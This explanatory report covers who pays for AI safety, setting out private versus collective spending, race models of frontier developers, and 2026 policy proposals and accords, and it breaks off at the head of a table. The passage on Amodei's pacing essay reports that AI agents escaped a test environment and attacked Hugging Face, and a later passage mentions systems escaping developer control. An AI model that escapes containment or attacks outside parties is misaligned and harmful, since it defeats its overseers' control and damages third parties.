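# Who pays for AI safety: private spending by developers and their staff, and collective rules such as pooled levies

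## What safety spending is and why firms may provide too little

Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer of artificial intelligence uses to make its systems less likely to cause harm, rather than more capable. The most relevant developers here are the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Economists call it private provision when a developer chooses this spending on its own, with no rule requiring its rivals to do the same. Under collective provision, a rule sets the spending for every developer, or a common fund pays for it. Developers and their employees often put less into safety on their own than they say the technology needs, and many of them support rules that would make everyone, including themselves, put in more. These two positions can be consistent, even though holding both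 can look like hypocrisy.

### What counts

The most familiar safety expense is research into how to make models behave as intended, followed by testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes many safety practices, including red-teaming (a group plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses), tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of systems in use, vetting of users, and staged release, in which a model goes to a small group first so that the developer can make changes before releasing it more widely.

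On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced several of these together. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident lay behind the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It had set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model operates) harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

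Delay differs from the other items on such a list because no invoice records it. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so six weeks is a good part of a lead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early statement of the problem by three people then at OpenAI, describes what a slower firm may lose. The first company to market can lock in users and secure scarce data, hardware and talent. The paper also counts the revenue a careful firm loses from products it declines to build, and the performance it gives up when it limits a product, as with a speed cap on a self-driving car. It acknowledges that being first is not always an advantage, since a latecomer can copy the front-runner's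 research.

Using computing power, or compute, for safety also involves a hidden tradeoff. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now. Taking it from capability research delays every later improvement, but gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. In one scenario, which assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a regulator lowers that chance to 51 percent by moving compute from customers to safety, much of it early on. Customers lose the equivalent of 11.5 percent of the services they would have had over the period. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not real-world estimates,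 but they show why the timing of safety spending matters as well as its size, because knowledge gained early protects everything that comes after.

Safety spending is easier to list than to separate from other development spending. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the better-rated ones. This teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, but also to do what customers ask, which they pay for, so it is unclear whether the cost belongs in the safety budget or the product budget. Anthropic's November measures raise the same difficulty because they include better training data, which can make a model both more capable and better behaved. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder, and that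 genuine safety research can advance capability.

The difficulty grows when money or permission depends on the label. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition for a scheme that would limit the compute companies use to improve capability. They want a definition that works even when companies relabel their work to escape it, and that experts can agree on how to apply in most cases. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet both conditions, they note, but it would leave companies unable to use their remaining compute on safety. They therefore choose to err toward counting harmless projects as capability work rather than letting capability projects pass as something else.

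Any published share of spending on safety depends on how safety is defined. This applies to the figure of 6 to 12 percent of computing resources for safety monitoring, which Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, took from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also applies to proposed minimums. Gan recalls a 2024 call by academics for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company could get much closer to a third by using a broad definition instead of a strict one, without moving any engineers to safety work.

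### Who gets the benefit

Some safety spending pays for itself. A model that makes fewer mistakes sells better, and a company that avoids scandals keeps its reputation and stays out of court. Askell and colleagues treat these as the ordinary commercial reasons for making any product safe, and add the wish to avoid burdensome regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that responsible practices also help with recruitment. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He calls the effect very strong but offers no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. Still, a company that competes for a small pool of researchers could well gain something this way.

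Competition can even increase this part of safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots might give bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee, and then each agency decides how much to spend on further training. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly errors takes business from its rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. The provider may spend too little, because its safety training benefits every agency but it receives only part of the value of that benefit after bargaining. The model covers only everyday errors like these, not catastrophic risks.

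Firms may also provide too little safety because some of the benefits go to people who aren't their customers. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Drivers have a reason to pay for better brakes, but pedestrians have a stronger one and take no part in the sale. With AI, the people at risk who have no part in the sale may be very numerous, and some are not born yet. Lawsuits are the usual remedy, but they become less effective as the harm grows because a company can lose no more than it owns. A disaster ten times larger than the company's total worth costs it the same as one that just bankrupts it.

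Safety research is also often a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. People free-ride on a public good when they pay little for it because other people's payments already benefit them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, as public goods. Once a good test becomes a public standard, regulators, researchers and business customers all rely on it, but the group that built it bears the cost, so too few groups build one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar point about safety research in general, where the costs come early and much of the benefit spills over to others. Amodei's strategy relies on this spillover, since he wants other companies to adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

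Most safety spending benefits both the firm and outsiders. Anthropic's restricted clusters keep a dangerous model away from criminals, which helps everyone. They also keep trade secrets away from competitors, which the company would want even if nobody else benefited. Firms are therefore likely to provide a fair amount of security and reliability on their own, and to fall furthest short on research that rivals can copy and on delay, which gives rivals an advantage.

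### The evidence for a shortfall

Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, which here means that a product's price leaves out some of the harm it does to society. They write that private actors have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are spread thinly, come late or are hard to trace to a source. Their example is a system that lets people create sexual images of someone without consent, where the harm falls on the victim. They add that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, because a company that holds back a model for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious one.

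This theory is standard, but there is little direct evidence for it. The passage on market failure says that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised", but gives no figure for what any developer spends on safety or would spend under different rules. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that the common safety measures several developers have adopted voluntarily are effective in the long term, and they conclude much the same about the practical effect of risk management as a whole. They also report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were voluntary, so developers clearly provide some safety without being required to. Governments have still acted on the theory. Singapore, for example, convened the meeting behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) to draw public and private money into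 safety research, so that it keeps pace with capabilities.

No known study has asked developers or their staff to choose directly between paying for safety themselves and paying into a common fund. The claims that they spend too little on safety when acting alone and would spend more together are therefore inferences from incentives and from what people say and do in public.

### Five firms and a billion dollars each

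In a hypothetical example, five firms each decide whether to spend 1 billion dollars on safety research that all of them can use. Each billion spent brings every firm, including the one that paid, 0.4 billion dollars in benefits. A firm's net gain or loss is therefore 0.4 billion dollars times the number of firms that spend, minus 1 billion if it is one of them.

| Other firms that spend | Result if this firm spends ($bn) | Result if it does not ($bn) |
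|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In every row, the firm does better by 0.6 billion if it keeps its money, because spending 1 billion gets it back only 0.4 billion, whatever the others do. If all five firms reason this way, none of them spends and none of them gains. If they instead vote for a rule that makes all of them spend, each pays 1 billion and gets back 2 billion, for a gain of 1 billion.

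So the same firm can refuse to pay alone and vote for the rule without contradicting itself. When it sets its own budget, it takes other firms' choices as fixed and compares paying with not paying, which are the two columns of a single row. When it votes, it compares the top right of the table, where nobody pays, with the bottom left, where everybody does. Askell and colleagues borrow the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn's distinction between people's preferences about their own behaviour and their preferences about the behaviour of others, which conflict in a collective action problem.

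The gap exists only for some values of b, the benefit in billions that each firm gets from each billion spent. If b is above 1, a firm will pay without any rule. If b is below 0.2, each firm gets back less than it put in even when all five pay, so the firms will vote the rule down. Between those values, no firm will pay alone, but the firms will support a rule that makes all five pay. This calculation leaves out people outside the five firms, who might gain enormously from spending that the firms reject. A rule that developers support can therefore still be much too weak for everyone else.

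The number of firms the rule covers also matters. If it binds only three of the five, each of the three gains 0.2 billion, while the other two gain 1.2 billion each without contributing. If it binds only two, both lose money. A firm that wants a rule therefore has good reason to insist that it cover every serious competitor. In 2018, Microsoft similarly called for regulation that would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the cost of safeguards, which may exceed their benefit to a firm that faces neither liability nor a rule against misuse.

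The firms in the example lose only money when they spend on safety, while real firms can also lose ground to their rivals, so the example understates the pressure to spend too little. But it also leaves out a reason to cooperate, because its five firms decide only once, while real companies deal with each other for years and can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make those companies pay for a larger share of their failures.

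### Other reasons for the same pattern

Incentives between firms are one explanation for why people spend little on safety but vote for more. Problems of self-control could also explain it, even for a firm with no rivals. Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads people to abandon plans when the time comes to carry them out. Economists usually model it with beta-delta discounting. For example, a manager might sincerely intend to move fifty engineers to safety work next quarter, then find when the quarter begins that a product launch needs them more. A law that takes effect next year may appeal to this manager because it requires nothing today and will still be in force when the temptation returns.

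One explanation concerns control rights, which are the legal power to decide for a firm, for example by electing its directors or approving its budget. Employees may want far more safety spending than the people who hold that power. An engineer who cannot change the budget can still sign a letter or vote for a politician who promises a law. A firm may therefore spend less on safety than its employees publicly call for, even though no one's wishes are inconsistent. Askell and colleagues touch on this point when they write that poor corporate governance can lead to bad decisions about risk, and that employees of technology companies have shown how much they care about what they build.

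The explanations differ on whether a firm would accept a contract that binds only itself to spend more on safety. In the five-firm example, the firm would refuse because it would lose 0.6 billion. A manager who knows that he puts things off might gladly sign. Where control rights are the obstacle, the decision depends on who has the authority to sign, so a change of directors could reverse it even if the competitors and the dates stayed the same.

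A single case can fit more than one of these. Anthropic accepted its delay alone, which no firm in the five-firm example would do, and in the same essay Amodei asked for legislation that would bind the whole industry. He describes competition that drives a race to the bottom as "very real", which points to incentives between firms. Anthropic may have delayed partly because a careful reputation attracts recruits and customers, or because the person who runs the company wanted to. It had also sold shares to the public for the first time eleven days earlier, so more investors now have a stake in what the next delay costs.

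## A model of firms that race although all would prefer to go slower

The five-firm example leaves out the race between developers and the chance that a disaster at one of them ruins the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models both. In this model, firms compete to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The firms may keep racing even when each expects to end up worse off, and they can gain from a rule that slows everyone down.

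### How a firm splits its resources

Each firm divides a limited stock of resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers teach, says in its account of the paper that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe is possible. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

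This simplified version of the model uses an illustrative formula and numbers that are not the paper's own, but it leads to the same main results. Several identical firms race, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources that all firms put into speed. The winner gains 100 if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, every firm loses 100. The chance of this disaster equals the share of the winner's own resources that it put into speed, so a firm that puts 30 percent into speed and 70 percent into safety has a 30 percent chance of causing disaster if it wins. The firms have already paid for their resources, and for now they don't mind how long AGI takes.

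Suppose one firm thinks about raising its speed by 1 percent, say from 30 percent of its resources to 30.3. It becomes a little more likely to win the prize. But each of its wins is also a little more likely to end in disaster, which leaves it 200 worse off than a safe win would, because it misses the prize of 100 and loses another 100. The race settles at an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own split. If n is the number of firms and p is the share that each puts into speed (and so also the chance of disaster), this happens when

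(n − 1)/n × (1 − p) × 100 = p × 200

The left side is the gain from a little more speed, and the right side is the harm from the added risk. Only the right side includes the loss from a disaster. A firm that overtakes an equally careful rival replaces the rival's 30 percent chance of disaster with its own 30 percent chance, and it would suffer equally from either disaster. Overtaking therefore always looks worthwhile, however likely a disaster is.

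The right side also omits the 100 that each of the other firms would lose in a disaster, because the firm choosing its speed ignores their losses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the same two motives, the contest for the prize and the harm to others, and adds discounting, the ordinary preference for having things sooner.

### Why another competitor adds speed

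When a firm raises its speed by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/n percent, where n is the number of firms. With two firms, the increase is only half a percent, because each firm already supplies half of the total speed and speeding up also raises that total. With five firms, the increase is 0.8 percent. Because extra speed improves a firm's chance by more when there are more firms, each firm moves resources towards speed in a crowded race.

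| Number of firms | Share each puts into speed (also the chance of disaster) | What each firm expects to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 |

In the paper, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because the firms put more of the pool into speed.

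### Racing for an expected loss

The last column of the table turns negative because adding firms lowers each one's chance of winning the prize but not the amount it loses in a disaster. With five firms, each has a one in five chance of winning, and the winner's system is safe 71 percent of the time, so each firm's expected gain is about 14. Each also faces a 29 percent chance of losing 100, whichever firm wins, which leaves it with a net expected loss of 14.

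Dropping out of the race would not protect a firm. If one of the five put nothing into speed while the others carried on as before, it would give up its chance of the prize and still face a 29 percent chance of disaster, for an expected loss of 29. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the point where this begins a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI, and above it they race even though they expect to lose. In the illustration the critical number is three, but it depends on how the prize compares with the loss. If the loss doubles to 200, three firms cut the share they put into speed from 25 to 18 percent, but each now expects to lose 9 instead of breaking even. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race as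 a decision about when to invest under uncertainty, similarly identifies a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss. This region grows as the shared catastrophe gets worse.

Nobody can confidently measure the prize or the loss for real developers, so it is unclear whether today's handful of leading companies is above or below the critical number. Their executives may also disagree about it. An executive who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, or would spare his company, would expect to gain from the race even if a more worried competitor enters it expecting to end up worse off.

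### When more resources make firms safer

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The critical number also determines whether the chance of catastrophe once it arrives rises or falls.

The reason depends on firms caring how soon they reach AGI. Suppose they discount the future by 5 percent a year, and that a firm putting everything into speed would need 20 years on average to get there. If every firm then has ten times the resources, the share each puts into speed falls from 24 to 21 percent when there are two firms, stays at 25 percent when there are three, and rises from 27 to 28 percent when there are five.

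The two firms expect to gain from AGI, and waiting delays that gain, so they hurry when resources are scarce. With more resources, they will reach AGI soon anyway and can be more careful. The five firms expect to lose from AGI, so they have a reason to hold back and delay it. With ten times the resources, AGI is close whatever any one of them does, and the same restraint delays it much less. They have less reason to hold back, so they speed up.

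This complicates proposals to limit computing power. A limit slows development, but if there are only a few firms, it could also make them less careful with the computing power they have left. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that a public project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious. A pooled levy also takes resources from every firm that pays it, so if there were only a few firms, it might make each one slightly less careful. The fund's safety work would have to make up for that.

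### Why they would accept a common limit

Suppose a government proposes a rule that bars each of the five firms from putting more than 10 percent of its resources into speed. The table shows what one firm can expect, depending on its own choice and those of the other four. The firms are again assumed to be patient.

| | Other four put 29% into speed | Other four put 10% into speed |
|---|---|---|
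| This firm puts 29% into speed | −14 | +12 |
| This firm puts 10% into speed | −20 | +8 |

Without a rule, all five firms race (top left) and each expects to lose 14. A firm that slows down alone moves to the bottom left and expects to lose 20, because it wins less often while its rivals stay just as dangerous. A joint promise to slow down would not hold, because a firm that broke it while the other four kept it would raise its expected gain from 8 to 12. A binding rule moves all five to the bottom right, where each expects to gain 8 instead of losing 14.

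The rule leaves each firm's chance of winning unchanged at one in five. When all the firms race, the extra speed gives none of them an advantage over the others, but it still adds risk.

Each firm would promise to slow down if that made the others do the same, but none has reason to believe its rivals' promises. A common rule makes those promises believable by committing all the firms to them. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that a firm's call for industry-wide rules need not come purely from public-minded restraint, since the rules also relieve it of pressure to keep up with less careful rivals. A firm may have both motives, and the model can't be used to separate them.

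Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a single firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slow down, because its rivals then slow down too. In the illustration, this works only for small reductions. If one of the five firms commits to 25 percent instead of 29, the others slow down very slightly and its expected loss falls from 14.3 to 14.1. If it commits to 10 percent, the others slow to 27 percent, too little to offset the wins it gives up, and its expected loss rises to 18. A firm that accepts a mild limit on itself alone may therefore be trying to influence its rivals rather than guard against its own weakness of will. Anthropic's six-week delay could be a small step of this kind if competitors slowed down in response.

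### Seeing that the others have stopped

The table assumes that the government can enforce the rule. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what two firms can achieve without enforcement. Each firm decides when to stop developing, and stopping is permanent. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from the technology it already has, but it earns less if its rival pulls ahead. As the most advanced technology improves, the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits rises or stays the same. The risk disappears only when both firms have stopped.

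When the risk is low relative to the profits from further progress, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. This is an easier problem than the one in the table, where a firm gains by breaking the agreement even after everyone else has slowed down. Here neither firm would want to continue alone, because that would keep its own profits at risk. If each can see immediately what the other does, both stop before the technology passes a certain limit. A firm near that limit can stop first because it knows that its rival will see this and follow.

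If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, each would rather wait for proof of this before stopping itself. If detection is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms also race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that its rival would not stop under any circumstances. Faster detection has a drawback at middling levels of trust, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

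*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Two equally advanced firms both pause if their technology is only moderately ahead of what safety research can handle, but race if it is far ahead. An agreement that would have worked early may therefore fail later. Fudenberg and Koh recall that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both men described their preferences accurately, reliable inspection might achieve much of what heavy penalties are supposed to do.

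### When accidents hurt only the firm responsible

The racing result depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster harms every firm equally. In the illustration, if only the firm at fault lost 100, five firms would put 22 percent of their resources into speed instead of 29 percent, and each would expect to gain 11. No firm would race at an expected loss, because it could stay out and avoid the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* likewise finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment.

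In Tsoy's model, by contrast, harm stays with the firm responsible, because each chatbot error raises a travel agency's cost of serving customers. The agencies compete by choosing how much to produce, and none wins a prize for being first.

Tsoy's formula for profits shows why agencies may spend more on safety than is good for them as a group. Suppose, for illustration, that two agencies are moderately close substitutes, each with a cost of 0.4 per unit of service and a profit of 58. Safety training would cut an agency's cost to 0.3. If one agency buys the training, its profit rises to 86, before paying for the training, and its rival's falls to 51. The buyer gains 28, but the two together gain only 22. If the training costs 25, each agency will buy it whatever the other does, and both will end up with 53 instead of 58.

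Unlike the firms in the race, the agencies would be better off with an agreement to spend *less* on safety, and their customers would probably be worse off under it. "More than maximises industry profit" is also a modest standard, since it leaves out people who have no part in the sale.

The language-model provider, by contrast, may spend too little, judged either by the industry's profits or by a measure that includes customers' gains. It doesn't bear the cost of accidents directly and earns a return on safety only through the fees it negotiates. The provider is the company in the model most like OpenAI or Anthropic, so Tsoy's result is less reassuring about frontier developers than about the businesses that buy from them. His model also covers only everyday errors and assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, whereas in the AGI race safety always slows firms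 down.

### When firms can learn from a rival's release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding when to release systems that may be unsafe. A firm that releases in the first of two periods gets a larger share of the market than one that follows in the second. Everyone then learns whether the first firm's system is safe, and if it isn't, the firm can withdraw it to prevent further harm. A firm that waits can run a beta test, a trial of varying accuracy before general release. The two systems are built in similar ways, so if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too.

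In this model, an immediate release loses money on average. If beta tests are perfectly accurate, the firms learn nothing from a release that they could not learn from a test, and their combined profit is highest if both wait. Either firm may still release early to secure the larger market share, and then both do. The incentive to release early is stronger when the two systems are more alike, because getting ahead of a rival is worthwhile when the rival's system is safe, and similar systems are more likely to both be safe.

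When beta tests are poor and the two systems carry exactly the same risk, one or both firms can hold back instead of racing, even though they would make more money together if both released at once. Each firm wants to free-ride on information by waiting for its rival to release first and discover the dangers at the rival's expense. A rule that made them wait longer would lower their combined profits further.

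Choi and colleagues find that as the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms first release too early, then too late, and finally not at all in the first period. In the last case competition causes no distortion, because the firms would also wait if they acted together. Firms release too early over a wider range of risks when the first to market has a larger advantage. In some cases, each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, but both release early because each fears missing out. A common rule would be easy to sustain in these cases, because neither firm would want to break it once it believed the other would comply.

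The difference from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes mostly from whether an unsafe system can be withdrawn. Firms may be willing to wait and learn from another firm's mistake if the industry can survive it, but they can't do this if the first serious mistake destroys the industry. The better assumption depends on the danger. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice can be withdrawn, but it may be impossible to recall stolen model weights or a system that has escaped its developer's control.

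Even when the two firms act as one, they do not necessarily do what is best for society, because others share both the harm and the benefits. Choi and colleagues show that the firms' interest matches society's when the ratio of external harm to the firm's liability equals the ratio of customers' benefit to its profit. For instance, if an accident would do 100 of harm and the firm must pay 20, outsiders bear the other 80, four times as much as the firm. Its incentives would be right only if its customers also gained four times as much from a safe product as it earned in profit. Setting liability this way would not end the race between the firms. To do that, a government would have to reduce the advantage of being first, make the systems less alike, or regulate release directly.

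### When a rule covers only part of the supply chain

In the AGI race, a common rule helps because it binds rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two partners: a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. They share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies, and the companies agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then builds the model to some level of safety, which the specialist can raise further.

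In the simplest version of the model, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. The table uses these formulas with invented numbers. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, the partners split the revenue equally, and adding x units costs x².

| Rule | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
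|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer's model must reach 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Model must reach 1.0 and product 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without regulation, each partner adds 0.5, for a total of 1.0. Then the regulator requires the finished product to reach at least 0.9. The developer now knows that the specialist will have to bring the product up to 0.9 even if the model arrives with no safety work. The developer therefore spends nothing on safety, and the specialist does all the work and stops at the minimum, so safety falls to 0.9. In a larger example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a minimum for specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields.

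The rule in the last row makes both partners better off. Without it, each pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue, so both add too little. The rule makes both add more, and each gains from what the other adds. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device. It works much like a common limit in the AGI race, except that it binds a supplier and its customer. They also find cases where such a rule improves the product's performance as well as its safety.

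In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for either the provider or the companies that use its AI model increases safety spending, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Unlike Laufer and colleagues, he does not find that weak rules backfire. He says the results differ because they simplify costs and do not directly model bargaining and competition between specialists. The timing of negotiations may also matter. Laufer's developer agrees its share of the revenue before it builds the AI model, so it can cut back on safety without receiving a smaller share. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees afterwards, when its customers already know how safe the AI model is.

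If real contracts resemble the ones in Laufer's model, we can't judge why a developer supports a regulation without knowing whom it would bind. In the table, the developer gains from a weak rule that binds only its customers, even though that rule makes the product less safe. It loses from a rule that binds only itself, although that rule raises safety by half. A developer that asks for rules on how others use AI could therefore be acting from self-interest alone. Self-interest would be a harder way to explain a request for strict rules on its own models, unless those rules also bound its partners or rivals.

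## What developers asked for in 2026 and what they accepted

In 2026 the leading American developers asked for rules on their own models, and nearly all of those rules would also have applied to their rivals. Some developers accepted limits that applied only to themselves, but these were milder than the ones they wanted in law.

### The June frameworks

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for regulating the most advanced models, eight days apart. Both dealt with preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers have an interest in preemption because it replaces many sets of rules with one, and the state rules may be stricter. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that OpenAI specified preemption far more fully than the parts that would make the rules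 work, such as how to measure a model's capabilities, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing.

Anthropic wanted less preemption. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it asks Congress to leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would let Congress override state safety laws only with a federal regime at least as strict. Developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A separate scheme would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company could pick the most lenient. The government could also block risky models, and Amodei wrote that regulators should stop or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

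### Amodei's three steps

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that developers could lose their understanding of the results. His second was an incident in July, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

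His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to make its competitors do the same.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

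The second step may be illegal without government help. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that such a deal could count as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which would raise serious problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver. Developers who all want to slow down have a reason to ask for a law even if they trust one another, because a private contract could lead to an antitrust case against them.

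Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei within hours and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Miller writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a variation of the plan.

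Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He was in effect defending private provision, since his argument assumes that each developer will hold back when it should.

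The evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. But the AI commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

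- monitoring of its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

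Zuckerberg praised the Accord as a significant positive step. This didn't require him to change his mind about a slowdown, because the Accord's four layers contain no limit on speed. The signatories also conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

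### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's six-week delay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside each company. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

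Anthropic plans to try a shorter version of the wait on its own, lasting 14 days.

Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve, but to pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own figures.

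The two companies differ most on who would decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relied on standards agreed between developers and gave governments no specific role, although it had called for mandatory regulation in September. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code.

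The table sets out what each measure would require of the developers.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Cost to the developer | Depends on rivals? |
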